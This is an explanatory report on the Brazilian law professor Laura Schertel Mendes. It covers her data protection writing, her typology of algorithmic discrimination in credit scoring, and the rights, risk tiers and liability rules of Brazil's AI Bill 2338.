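# Laura Schertel Mendes on regulating artificial intelligence

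## Laura Schertel Mendes and the data protection law behind her work

Laura Schertel Ferreira Mendes is a Brazilian law professor who works on data protection and the regulation of artificial intelligence. In 2022 she was rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, of a commission of jurists that the president of Brazil's Senate appointed to draft an AI law. The commission's draft became Bill No. 2338 of 2023 (Bill 2338), which the Senate passed in December 2024. The draft combines duties that increase with a system's danger and rights that affected people can enforce. Mendes has publicly defended this combination since then, and both parts go back to her earlier writing on personal data.

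### Career and posts

Mendes teaches at two institutions in Brasília. She is adjunct professor of civil law at the University of Brasília (UnB), where she also earned her first degree and her master's. As of July 2026, she was also director of graduate studies and research, coordinator of the professional master's programme in law, and director of the Centre for Law, Internet and Society (CEDIS) at IDP, a private institute best known for its law school, according to IDP's *Governing Body*. IDP set up CEDIS to research fundamental rights online, chiefly privacy, data protection and free expression. The centre runs research groups and workshops, produces publications, and brings academics together with officials, companies and civil society, according to IDP's *Edital para Seleção de Membros Voluntários* (2021).

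Mendes has a doctorate in private law from Humboldt University in Berlin. She received it summa cum laude, according to the author note in *Discriminação Algorítmica* (2019), her article on algorithmic discrimination with the lawyer Marcela Mattiuzzo. She later held a research fellowship at Goethe University in Frankfurt. *Laura Schertel Mendes*, a short biography from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also lists her as a member of Brazil's national data protection council.

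She came to the subject through consumer protection. While writing her master's thesis, she worked at the Ministry of Justice's federal consumer protection department, and in 2010 she helped supervise its data protection manual, written by the Brazilian scholar Danilo Doneda (2010). Her thesis cites his book on the move from privacy to data protection throughout. IDP's *Laura Schertel Ferreira Mendes* credits her with co-writing the draft that led to Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD. It also says she was rapporteur of an earlier commission of jurists in the Chamber of Deputies on another data protection bill.

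The AI commission drew members from the same circle, including Doneda and Claudia Lima Marques, a consumer law scholar who had sat on the examining board for Mendes's thesis. At the commission's opening meeting, Doneda warned against treating AI as an extension of data protection, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He said the concepts and legal tools had already settled when Brazil wrote its internet and data protection laws, but those for AI had not.

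### Two books on data protection

Her 2014 book, *Privacidade, proteção de dados e defesa do consumidor* ("Privacy, data protection and consumer protection"), presents data protection as a new fundamental right, with constitutional rank and separate from the older right to privacy. Her master's thesis, *Transparência e privacidade* (2008), sets out the reasoning for such a right step by step. She finished it ten years before Brazil had a general data protection law.

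The thesis begins with the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who argued in 1890 for a right to privacy against photographers and newspapers. They wanted a right to keep others out, and the early court cases mostly concerned celebrities. Once computers let companies and governments store and combine records on everybody, isolation was no longer the main concern. Mendes prefers the American scholar Alan Westin's definition of privacy as a claim to decide when, how and to what extent information about oneself reaches others.

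Mendes considers choice an important part of the right to privacy. Some German jurists wanted the authorities to stop reality shows that filmed contestants day and night, arguing that the contestants had given up their privacy and dignity. Mendes sides with two Portuguese constitutional scholars, Gomes Canotilho and Jónatas Machado, who replied that the contestants were using their right to privacy by deciding what to reveal, and that without this choice the right would become a duty.

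The argument cannot rest on control alone, though, because Mendes also holds that consumers have very little of it. Companies collect data on them from many sources, and the market, in her view, deepens their weakness. Some of the resulting harms are not about secrecy. Her examples are health insurers that use patients' genetic data and supermarkets that discriminate by postcode. A postcode is hardly intimate, but its use is serious because it can lead to discrimination. She applies the same reasoning to Brazilian constitutional law, where she sees no legal use in ranking "intimacy" above "private life". Data protection therefore has to serve equality as well as liberty. Since careless processing harms many people at once, individual lawsuits are not enough, and the right needs collective enforcement and a public regulator's attention.

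This right is broad. Mendes wants data protection to cover social mobility, merit and the allocation of risk, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether anti-discrimination law would handle some of these better. She would have to answer that the harm begins when the data is processed, long before anyone can point to a refusal and the reason for it. That seems right for automated scoring, since people who are turned away seldom know which data counted.

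The 2008 thesis already covers both rights and risks. One part deals with consent and the claims of the "data subject", the person whom the data describe, and another with the risks that processing creates for consumers. But the thesis treats risk mainly as a reason to have a law. It also covers an older kind of grading, in which sensitive data face tighter limits, and discusses whether the law should focus on sensitive uses of data instead of sensitive types.

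Her German thesis, published as the book *Schutz vor Informationsrisiken und Gewährleistung einer gehaltvollen Zustimmung* ("Protection from information risks and the guarantee of meaningful consent"; Schertel Mendes, 2015), examines when private companies may lawfully process personal data. It starts from the right to informational self-determination, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised in its 1983 judgment on the national census. Schertel Mendes finds a tension in that judgment between a person's control over their data and protection against what others may do with it. She wants to shift the emphasis from a person's general power over their data to protection that depends on the danger.

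Mendes argues that German and European law rely too heavily on consent. People agree to terms they do not understand, with companies they cannot bargain with, so their consent often only appears voluntary. They also give it when the data is collected, before anyone can foresee how the data will be used or what decisions will follow, so a procedural check at that point misses those effects.

Her remedy has two tiers. Ordinary processing would be permitted on broad grounds, with safeguards to keep data in the context for which a company collected it. Higher-risk situations would face additional procedural and substantive limits. She examines two of these situations, internet tracking and companies' use of data to make decisions about people. For such decisions, she identifies opacity, error and discrimination as the problems and calls for objective criteria of fairness. Under this scheme, a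 shop that stores an address to deliver a parcel would need little more than a general permission, while a lender that scores applicants would have to show that the scoring is fair. Alongside both tiers, she still calls for meaningful consent.

This is recognisably the structure of her later position on AI, but much was still missing. She grades the processing of personal data by private parties, which leaves out the police and any AI system that harms people without using data about them. The individual's role centres on consent and influence over how data is used. The right to have an automated decision explained, and then to challenge it, became central only with the AI bill.

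### What Brazilian law already provides

The LGPD, Law No. 13.709 of 2018, governs how companies and public bodies use personal data, and a national data protection authority, the ANPD, supervises them. Two of the law's provisions matter for AI.

Article 6 of the data protection law sets out a principle of non-discrimination, which prohibits processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. The word "purposes" is a weak point because it makes the rule harder to apply when a statistical model disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. A lender who sets out to exclude the group, by contrast, plainly breaks the rule.

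The other is Article 20, on decisions that a computer makes alone. A person whose interests such a decision affects, for instance an applicant refused credit, may ask for a review and for the criteria and procedures behind the decision, though the company can withhold trade secrets. If it does, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, of the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compared this with the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, at a seminar for the commission in June 2022, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 8ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Regulators and courts have read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, with some exceptions, and even where an exception applies, a person can demand human intervention. Article 20 allows such decisions and lets the person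 question them afterwards.

The law also does not guarantee that a person will carry out the review. The 2018 text gave a right to review "by a natural person", but a provisional measure, a decree with the immediate force of law, removed those words in December 2018. In 2019 Congress tried to restore human review in a paragraph that left the ANPD to adapt the duty to the size of the company and the volume of its processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph on the grounds that human review would make the business models of many companies unworkable, especially start-ups, and would interfere with credit analysis and so reduce the supply of credit. The veto stood, so a bank can respond to a request for review by having another program check the first one.

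The cost argument has some merit, because a large lender makes a huge number of automated decisions. But the vetoed paragraph already allowed for lighter duties on small firms, which weakened the part of the objection about start-ups.

In February 2022 Constitutional Amendment No. 115 added the protection of personal data, "including in digital media", to the list of fundamental rights in Article 5 of the Constitution. According to a data protection book from Alta Books (2025), the amendment made explicit that this right is separate from privacy. Mendes had asked for this in 2008. Because of the amendment, Congress cannot abolish the right by ordinary legislation, and courts can measure other laws against it. The amendment does not restore human review, because the Constitution guarantees the right "under the terms of the law" and leaves the details to statute. Weeks later, at the commission's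 first meeting, Mendes named data protection, equality and due process among the constitutional rights that any AI law would have to secure.

Zanfir-Fortuna gave the commission an example of a gap in data protection law that a separate AI law could fill. A Hungarian company had run recordings of customers' calls through an AI system that was supposed to detect emotions, so that staff could call the angriest people back first. The Hungarian data protection authority found several breaches of the GDPR and fined the company about 650,000 euros, but the system's developer faced no consequences.

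### Regulating by risk and regulating by rights

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. Mendes explained it to senators in October 2023 by comparing a junk email filter, which can do little damage, with a face recognition system, which can lead to someone's imprisonment (Senado Federal, *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). In her example, the filter's developer should have few duties, while whoever builds or runs the face recognition system should have to document it, test its accuracy and manage its data.

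Rights-based regulation gives enforceable rights to the people affected by a decision. Someone refused a loan because of a credit score can demand to know the criteria and challenge the result, even if no inspector has examined the bank. Risk-based supervision can prevent harm and does not depend on victims coming forward. People can use enforceable rights to challenge errors that supervisors miss, but only if they know that the decision was automated and have the means to object.

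Whether graded duties and individual rights fit together depends on what the law counts as a risk. Alessandro Mantelero, of the Polytechnic University of Turin, told the commission's seminar that a regulator can weigh risks against benefits and give human rights and efficiency equal standing, so that smoother city traffic might justify some loss of free movement. The regulator can instead put rights first and ask how far a system endangers them. Graded duties and individual rights serve the same end only under this second approach.

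The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the best-known risk-based AI law. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm. High-risk systems are either safety components in products such as medical devices or machinery, or AI for listed uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before sale. A system for a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no new duties. General-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots, have separate rules, with heavier duties for the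 most powerful. The Act contains few individual rights, though Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

### Bill 2338 up to the Senate vote

- February 2022: Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco creates the commission of jurists, with Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, as its chair and Mendes as rapporteur.
- 30 March 2022: The commission holds its first meeting. It has 18 members and 120 days to draft a replacement for three earlier AI bills.
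- June 2022: Foreign specialists address the commission's international seminar.
- December 2022: The commission delivers its final report and draft law, well after the original deadline.
- 3 May 2023: Pacheco introduces the draft in the Senate as Bill 2338.
- 17 October 2023: Mendes and four other members of the commission take part in a hearing of the Senate's temporary committee on AI.
- 5 December 2024: The temporary committee approves a revised text by its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes.
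- 10 December 2024: The full Senate passes the bill, which then goes to the Chamber of Deputies.

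## The 2019 article on algorithmic discrimination

Mendes's 2015 German book listed discrimination, opacity and error among the problems of automated decisions. In 2019, she and Marcela Mattiuzzo, who had worked at Brazil's competition authority, wrote an article solely about discrimination. They do not say who wrote which part, so this report attributes the argument to both.

Lenders first saw automated scoring as a way around the prejudices of loan officers. Mendes and Mattiuzzo explain why this often failed. A programmer who thinks women make poor mechanical engineers can build that belief into a hiring program, but the same result can occur even if the programmer doesn't believe this, because most of the engineers in the data are men and the program may use sex as a predictor. Cases where the prediction is accurate are harder to judge.

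### Why an accurate generalisation can be unfair

The article starts from the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer's distinction between sound and unsound generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. A sound generalisation can hold for every member of a group ("all humans are mortal"), for most of them, or only by comparison with other groups. "Bulldogs have bad hips" is sound even if most bulldogs have healthy hips, as long as bad hips are more common in bulldogs than in dogs generally. Unsound generalisations have no such support. Examples are the claim that people born under Aries are impulsive and the Italian physician Cesare Lombroso's theory that long arms and an asymmetrical face mark out a born criminal.

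Credit scores mostly use the comparative kind. A lender can mark down an address because its residents default more often than people elsewhere, even if most of them repay.

Schauer points out that people use the word "prejudice" for both unsound generalisations and sound ones with exceptions, because they feel that everyone deserves individual treatment. No legal system could judge every case individually. Most people accept a minimum voting age and speed limits, even though these rules shut out some 15-year-olds who would vote responsibly and hold back some very good drivers.

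The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow explained in the early 1970s how unequal treatment can arise without hostility. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they use something visible, such as sex or education, as a proxy. Employers who believe that women are more likely to put family before work may prefer a man, even though they know nothing about the particular woman they are interviewing. Economists call this statistical discrimination. In their theory it can be rational, but they leave others to judge whether it is fair.

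Mendes and Mattiuzzo also take from this literature a distinction between endogenous differences, which discrimination helps to sustain, and exogenous differences, which it does not affect. Women have historically done more of the housework and childcare, partly because employers offered them fewer opportunities. Employers who refuse to hire women because of their domestic duties help to keep that pattern going, so the difference is endogenous. Young men pay more for car insurance than young women because they have more accidents, but paying more does not make them crash more often, so that difference is exogenous. Credit looks more like employment than like car insurance on this test, since a higher interest rate means larger instalments and so a greater chance of default.

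The point about unusual individuals comes from the German constitutional lawyer Gabriele Britz. Companies often judge risk by traits that have no obvious link to it but tend to occur alongside it. Someone who has the trait but not the risk is then penalised for other people's behaviour.

Mendes and Mattiuzzo therefore count as algorithmic discrimination both classifications that rest on bad statistics and statistically sound ones that treat a person only as a member of a group. They say that the sound ones can be unjust "in some cases". This qualification matters because, as they acknowledge, every statistical model puts some people in the wrong group. On a literal reading of their definition, every model discriminates, and so does the voting age. They need a further test to pick out the unjust cases, and they supply one for only some of their four types.

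### The four types

Discrimination by statistical error comes from mistakes by the people who collect the data or write the code. The article cites a report to Congress by the US Federal Trade Commission, which put the error rate in American credit reports between 10% and 21%, depending on the kind of error. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using the Court System to Resolve Credit Disputes for Entrepreneurs*, which describes a project in Brazil, lists mistaken identity, outdated data and creditors who fail to update their records as common causes of errors.

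Discrimination by generalisation happens when the model works properly and still misjudges someone. The example is a loan applicant who lives in an area associated with poverty. If the model has no data on the applicant except the address, it gives a poor score, even if the applicant earns far more than the neighbours.

A third type, discrimination through sensitive information, covers models that use legally protected data or proxies for them. The article's example is a credit score that uses data on religion. Brazil's 2011 law on the *cadastro positivo*, a register of how people repay their debts, forbids using such data. The law also forbids using data on social and ethnic origin, according to the explanatory text of a bill published by the Senado Federal.

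Mendes and Mattiuzzo consider a classification discriminatory when it uses sensitive data and either the trait is endogenous or the group singled out has a history of discrimination. Car insurance that classifies young men by sex meets neither of the other two conditions, so they are willing to allow it. A discriminatory classification harms everyone in the group, including people whom the statistics describe correctly, and automation makes it harder for the group to escape its position.

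The last type limits the exercise of rights. German credit bureaus lowered the scores of people who asked to see their own score, because people who checked often were statistically more likely to default. The correlation may have been real, but the bureaus were penalizing people for using their legal right to see their data. Germany responded by amending its data protection act, in section 6(3), to bar anyone from using a person's exercise of a data protection right against them. For this type, Mendes and Mattiuzzo look at how closely the information is tied to a right and how severely its use limits that right.

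People discover errors in their files by asking to see them, so the German practice discouraged the main way of correcting the bureaus' mistakes.

### Eighty good borrowers

In a hypothetical version of the neighbourhood case, 100 people from one district apply for the same loan, and 20 of them would default. The lender knows only their addresses and refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. Its model gives each applicant a 20% risk, which is correct for the group, so the lender refuses them all, including the 80 who would have repaid.

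The lender's 10% limit makes sense if one default costs as much as nine repaid loans earn. Lending to everyone would then earn 80 units from repaid loans and lose 180 on defaults.

Now suppose the lender also looks at payslips, which split the applicants into a group of 60 with 3 future defaulters and a group of 40 with 17. The first group's risk is 5%, so the lender accepts it and makes 30 units of profit, and 57 good borrowers get their loans. The other 23 good borrowers are still refused. Better information reduces this kind of injustice but doesn't end it, and the lender has to collect more personal data, which makes it an awkward remedy for a scholar of data protection.

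A lender that refuses all 100 also never finds out that 80 of them would have repaid, so it cannot tell from its own records that the rule is too crude.

Mendes and Mattiuzzo do not match remedies to their types. The following matches are an inference from their definitions.

| Type | Remedy most likely to help | Why another remedy may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | Access to the data, correction, and testing of the model | A ban on sensitive data leaves wrong entries in place |
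| Generalisation | Review by a person who can look at further evidence, such as payslips | An audit for errors finds none, because the model is accurate |
| Sensitive information | A ban on the data and close proxies, with tests of results by group | Review of one file does not reveal a pattern across the group |
| Limits on the exercise of rights | A rule against using the exercise of the right | Disclosure alone tells people that using the right will cost them |

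The first two remedies depend largely on individuals coming forward, and the other two need a general rule and somebody to enforce it. This gives some support to Mendes's later view that an AI law needs both individual rights and supervision, though that conclusion is not in the article.

### Transparency and human review

The second half of the article is about remedies, chiefly transparency. Its main example of opacity is the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after a program called COMPAS rated him likely to reoffend. His lawyers could not examine how the program had reached its rating, because its method was confidential. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge had not relied on the rating alone.

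In *The Scored Society* (2014), the American law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale argue that everyone should be able to see the data that companies hold on them. Ideally, they would also let the public inspect the logic of scoring systems, and they see little evidence that this would hold back innovation. They also want government experts to test the systems for bias, with access to the source code and the programmers' notes.

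The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), give four reasons why transparency is not enough:

- It may be unattainable, because of national security or because people who know the rules can game them.
- It may be insufficient, since nobody can reliably check software from its code if its designers did not build it for checking.
- It proves little where chance plays a part. Anyone can read the code of a lottery, but running it again produces different winners.
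- It cannot keep up with systems that go on learning and changing after their release.

Kroll and colleagues prefer procedural checks, which would show that a system applied its rules properly.

Some of these objections matter more than others for credit scoring. The one about chance hardly matters, because a lender has no good reason to decide at random. Gaming is a concern for only some inputs. If people start paying their bills on time to improve their score, the lender should welcome it. Learning systems are the more serious difficulty, because an explanation given last month may not fit a refusal made this month. Even so, a lender could keep a copy of the version that made each decision.

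Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), doubt that transparency gives people what they need, since someone who learns why a bank refused them a loan still has no loan. They warn that transparency could become as "meaningless" as the consent people already give online, and would prefer better systems from the start and agencies with the power to inspect them. The comparison fits Mendes's complaint about consent in her German book. A right to information can fail in the same way if people cannot use the document they receive.

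The article also presents a more hopeful view. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein and colleagues argue that, with the right rules, discrimination is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person, because investigators can learn things by testing a program that they couldn't learn by questioning a human. For example, an auditor can change an applicant's sex and run the program again, which isn't possible with a loan officer.

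Mendes and Mattiuzzo do not say which of these tools is best, but they conclude that people must be central to automation whichever ones a country adopts. They say the teams that design a system should be diverse, understand its effects on the world, and test it before it decides real cases. When someone challenges a decision, the reviewer should understand how the algorithm works and be able to change the result. Ideally, the reviewer would also ask whether the system itself needs fixing.

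This is more demanding than the requirement of review "by a natural person" that Brazil had removed from its data protection law, the LGPD. That wording would have allowed a clerk to read the score, agree with it and close the file. The reviewer's power to change the decision matters a great deal. But in the invented example, all 80 good borrowers would have to ask for a review, and most people who are turned down for a loan probably try another bank instead.

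### The missing legal basis

The article's title names a concept, a legal basis and a typology, but no section covers the legal basis. Mendes and Mattiuzzo mention the law only in passing, when they refer to the ban in the credit register law and the German amendment, and when they remark that the LGPD should bring the debate to Brazil. They never work out which of their four types Brazilian law prohibits.

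That gap matters because credit scoring was already clearly lawful. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had upheld it in Special Appeal 1,419,697/RS, as *O Credit Scoring à Luz da LGPD* recounts, and developers of scoring systems cite business secrecy when people ask for their formulas. The LGPD also lets companies process personal data to protect credit without the person's consent, as Maranhão and Campos explain in a 2019 article on IDP's journal site. A refused applicant would therefore have to challenge how the lender scores applicants, and the LGPD's rule against discriminatory "purposes" is little help against a coding error or a crude generalisation.

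Mattiuzzo's master's dissertation, *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019), covers some of the missing law. Written in English, it deals with the right to equality and compares American, German and Brazilian law. Mattiuzzo thanks Mendes in it as one of four "informal advisers". Mendes and Mattiuzzo also wrote a later chapter in English, "Algorithms and discrimination: the case of credit scoring in Brazil", for *Personality and Data Protection Rights on the Internet* (2022), edited by Albers and Sarlet. The chapter narrows the subject from algorithmic discrimination in general to a single Brazilian market, which is a sensible change because the article took most of its cases from the United States and Germany.

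### Overlapping types and the evidence from Brazil

Brazilian scholars have taken up the typology. Sainz, Gabardo and Ongaratto (2024), in *Discriminação Algorítmica no Brasil*, call it innovative and note that no agreed classification exists. They reviewed 36 Brazilian legal publications and found a young field that repeatedly discussed similar cases. They also broaden the category of discrimination through sensitive information to include omitting such information when a fair result depends on it, which is nearly the opposite of the original example.

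American evidence shows why they might want this. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an online lending platform whose model left out race and sex, as US lenders do to comply with fair lending law. The model overestimated the risk of women and underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and sex would have corrected both errors, which would have benefited women, but Black borrowers would presumably have lost their relatively favourable prices. Correcting statistical error can therefore mean using information that the rule on sensitive information forbids, and the typology does not establish which should take priority.

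The types also overlap in the article's leading example, the use of a person's address, which seems to be a case of generalisation but can also stand in for race. Vilarino and Vicente (2020), in *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring*, tested this with Brazilian data. They trained an experimental model on 98,698 real records to predict who would default within a year. The model used ten pieces of information, including age, credit history and the first three digits of the postcode, but not race. They then measured how much the postcode raised or lowered each person's predicted risk and compared the averages with census data.

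The correlation between the postcode's effect and the share of non-white residents was 83%. Changing only the postcode of people in the state of São Paulo to one in Bahia, where far more residents are not white, lowered their credit score in 99.8% of cases. Replacing the postcode with the share of non-white residents produced a model that performed almost identically. Among people who repaid, the model was more likely to wrongly classify those in the North, Northeast and Centre-West as defaulters than those in the whiter South and Southeast.

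The experiment shows that a lender achieves little by deleting race and keeping the postcode, although it did not use a working bank's model and does not separate race from regional poverty. Mendes and Mattiuzzo's definition of sensitive information includes proxies, so it covers this result, but their creditworthy applicant from a poor neighbourhood may then fall under two of their categories. If the address is only a crude generalisation, the applicant needs a chance to show a payslip, but if it works as a proxy for race, the lender may have to stop using it.

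In the wider credit market, white men with formal jobs paid an average annual interest rate of 85% on consumer credit in 2024, white women 92%, Black men 98% and Black women 105%, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Cidadania Financeira 2025* (2025). These averages do not adjust for income or type of loan, and the groups borrow differently. For instance, Black cardholders in formal jobs carry more of their card balances at interest, the most expensive way to borrow. The gaps are therefore suggestive, but they cannot prove on their own that any scoring model is biased.

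Two other findings make it harder to attribute all differences in lending to risk. Bonomo, Cavalcanti and colleagues, in a working paper for the central bank, found that Brazilians on low incomes paid higher interest rates even after controls for several risk factors. According to the IC2 Institute, lenders rejected Black and brown entrepreneurs more often than white ones during the pandemic, although they applied at similar rates. Neither finding is conclusive, because the first is about income and the second is not about algorithms.

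Moura (2025), in *O Racismo Algorítmico no Crédito para Empreendimentos Negros no Brasil*, a doctoral thesis from Mendes's university, treats biased scoring as a modern form of structural racism. The thesis reviews existing literature and adds no new data, but its starting point shows a limit of the typology. Sorting cases by what went wrong inside the model can split one group's experience among separate categories of error, generalisation and proxy.

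Missing data makes it hard to check a real Brazilian lender for discrimination. Vilarino and Vicente had to use census data because Brazil has no strong tradition of recording race, and a lender that doesn't record ethnic origin cannot easily tell whether postcode is acting as a proxy for it. A lender could keep race out of the score but let an independent auditor use it to test the results. Mendes and Mattiuzzo object to classifying people by sensitive data, but such an audit would not use race to decide anyone's loan.

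## The draft AI bill of 2022 and the rights it gives

The Senate set up the commission of jurists because of Bill 21/2020. The Chamber of Deputies had approved the bill in September 2021 by 413 votes to 15, according to Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*. The bill consisted mostly of principles and would have required anyone harmed by an AI system to prove that someone was at fault. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the commission's chair, said that critics found the text vague and that the liability rule was perhaps its most criticised part, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

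### How the commission worked

The commission held 12 public hearings over four days in April and May 2022, with speakers from government, universities, business and civil society. More than 50 people spoke for over 30 hours in total, according to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), though Mendes at the time gave totals of about 60 guests and over 20 hours. The commission also received 102 written submissions and held a two-day international seminar in June. Senate staff contributed a study of AI regulators in 31 countries.

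In May the members divided the drafting among five groups. Miriam Wimmer coordinated the group on rights and governance, Bruno Bioni the one on risk and impact assessment, and Danilo Doneda the one on supervision. As rapporteur, Mendes pulled the evidence together and was responsible for presenting the final document, but she headed none of the groups. Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) shows that on 18 May she summarised the hearings from the transcripts and from notes sent by other members, and that Cueva told members to send her any corrections. The commission approved its report unanimously on 1 December. The draft is a joint text, so an article in it is evidence of Mendes's own view only if she also defended it herself.

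Mendes's views are clearer in her May summary, where she said that principles can guide judges but are often less useful to developers, who need concrete obligations and procedures. She saw some consensus on this across all 12 panels. The final report records more disagreement. Most speakers wanted concrete rules, but the lawyer Ana Paula Bialer advised against setting out rights in detail, and Gisela Sampaio da Cruz Guedes, a specialist in civil liability, was not sure that Brazil needed an AI bill.

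### What Mendes told the Senate in 2023

Mendes explained the finished text to senators at a hearing on 17 October 2023, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). She said that people design and run AI systems and that the systems fail as people do, so the law has to provide ways to correct the errors.

One of her examples was Amazon's hiring tool, which discriminated by gender because it had learned from past hiring. She considered such discrimination especially dangerous in Brazil, where AI could make structural racism worse.

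She also told the senators that 90% of people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil are Black, crediting the figure to the researcher Pablo Nunes. That figure matches a survey by the Security Observatory Network, which monitored arrests itself because there were no official data. Figueira and colleagues report that the network counted 151 arrests in Bahia, Ceará, Paraíba, Rio de Janeiro and Santa Catarina between March and October 2019, and that 90.5% of the people whose race was known were Black.

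The figure was four years old when Mendes used it and covered only five states. It includes all arrests, not just mistaken ones, and does not show whether the cause was the software, the list of wanted people or ordinary policing. Figueira and colleagues blame both the software, which is worse at telling Black people apart, and the databases, which contain mostly Black faces. They put the Black share of Brazil's population at about 56%, so the gap is large even if some of these states have a higher share. Mendes used the figure to argue that such systems must be transparent and accountable, and her argument holds whichever cause is the main one.

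She then divided the bill into three parts: principles and rights, risk categories with their governance duties, and supervision.

### The rights and when they apply

Bill 2338 kept the commission's wording and article numbers. Campos Thomaz Advogados' English translation, *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23* (2023), follows the same text and numbering. Some of the bill's rights apply to every AI system, while others depend on how seriously a decision affects someone.

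| Right | Article | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| To know in advance that a system is automated, what it does, who operates it and what kinds of personal data it uses | 7 | Every system |
| To have a decision, prediction or recommendation explained on request | 8 | Every system |
| To fair treatment, without direct or indirect discrimination | 12 | Every system |
| To contest a result and ask for a review | 9 | Relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests |
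| To human intervention or review | 10 | The same, unless it is demonstrably impossible |
| To have a human make the final decision | 11 | Effects that are hard to reverse, or danger to life or physical safety |

People also have privacy and data protection rights throughout, under existing law. They can enforce all these rights before regulators or in court, alone or collectively (Article 6).

The right to contest applies even to systems that are not on the bill's high-risk list, so a person seriously harmed by one can still demand a review. The right to an explanation has no threshold, which seems excessive. Read literally, Article 8 would let a listener demand reasons for a song recommendation and expect an answer within 15 days.

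In its explanatory statement, the commission calls the purpose of these rights "informational due process". People should be able to respond to any fully or partly automated decision that may affect their rights, and to defend themselves against it. Each right depends on the one before it, because people can hardly contest a decision without knowing that it was automated and which criteria it was based on. Mendes similarly told the senators that people must be able to understand the criteria used to judge them.

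Article 9 also lets people challenge inferences that rest on unsuitable data or unreliable statistics, or that fail to take proper account of their individual characteristics. These grounds resemble Mendes and Mattiuzzo's 2019 account of statistical error and unfair generalisation. Their paper may have influenced the draft, but the resemblance doesn't prove it.

### Banned uses, high-risk uses and liability

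Article 14 bans three uses of AI:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to harm their own health or safety;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people to the same end;
- universal scoring of citizens by the state, where it is illegitimate or disproportionate, to decide who gets goods, services or public programmes.

Live facial recognition by the police is not on this list, although speakers at the hearings had proposed banning it. Article 15 would allow continuous remote identification in public places only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual criminal case. Even then, the police could use it only for crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, for finding victims or missing people, or for crimes in progress.

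Article 17 lists 14 high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, essential services, medical diagnosis, courts, border control, criminal investigation and biometric identification. The supervisory authority could add others after public consultation.

The supplier of any system must assess its level of risk before launch and keep a record (Article 13). All suppliers and operators must take basic measures for security, transparency and data management (Article 19). High-risk systems also need technical documentation, automatic logs, accuracy tests, checks for bias and human supervisors who can override the result (Article 20). Public bodies must hold a consultation before they use a high-risk system, and must stop using it if they cannot substantially reduce the risks.

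High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment (Articles 22 to 26). A functionally independent team must record the foreseeable risks and the benefits, how many people the system might harm and how badly, the results of tests for discrimination, and the risk that remains after any safeguards. If the harm might be irreversible, the team must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The team updates the assessment throughout the system's life, and its conclusions are published in a public database, with trade secrets left out.

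This process is weakest at the start, because the supplier decides whether its own system is high-risk. The authority can overrule the supplier, but only if it notices the mistake. Thiago Sombra, another member of the commission, described the impact assessment to the senators as the company's own judgement of its product, which he meant as praise for a law that leaves room for business.

If a high-risk system causes damage, its supplier or operator is liable without proof of fault, in proportion to its part in the damage (Article 27). For other systems, the bill presumes fault and the company has to disprove it. A company escapes liability if it shows that it did not supply, use or profit from the system, or that the victim, a third party or an outside event was solely to blame. Consumer law continues to apply. Mendes stressed that a person or company must always be responsible, never the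 AI system itself.

Mendes described supervision as a "hybrid" of one coordinating authority and the existing sector regulators. The government would choose the authority, which could suspend a company's system or fine the company up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per infraction. She argued that without a central body nobody would apply the law consistently, but that the sector regulators were needed too.

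### What happens when a bank refuses a loan

Suppose a bank uses a scoring system from a software company, and the system turns down a woman who earns a good salary but lives in a poor district. The software company is the supplier and the bank is the operator.

The supplier of a credit-scoring system and the bank that uses it both have duties before a customer applies for credit. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so the supplier must have classified the system as high-risk, and the authority must have received an impact assessment. The documentation, logs and test results must also exist. The bank must tell the customer that the process is automated, what role its staff play, what kinds of data the system uses and how the result could affect them.

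After the refusal, she can ask for the main factors behind it, the data used and their source, and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion in her case. The answer must be free, in language she can understand, and given within 15 days, which can be extended to 30 in a complex case. It must also tell her how to contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 8 does not name who has to reply, but the bank is the obvious choice, since it made the decision and the authority hears complaints against operators. The bank may still refuse to reveal part of the formula, because Article 20 protects trade secrets when companies explain how high-risk systems reach their results.

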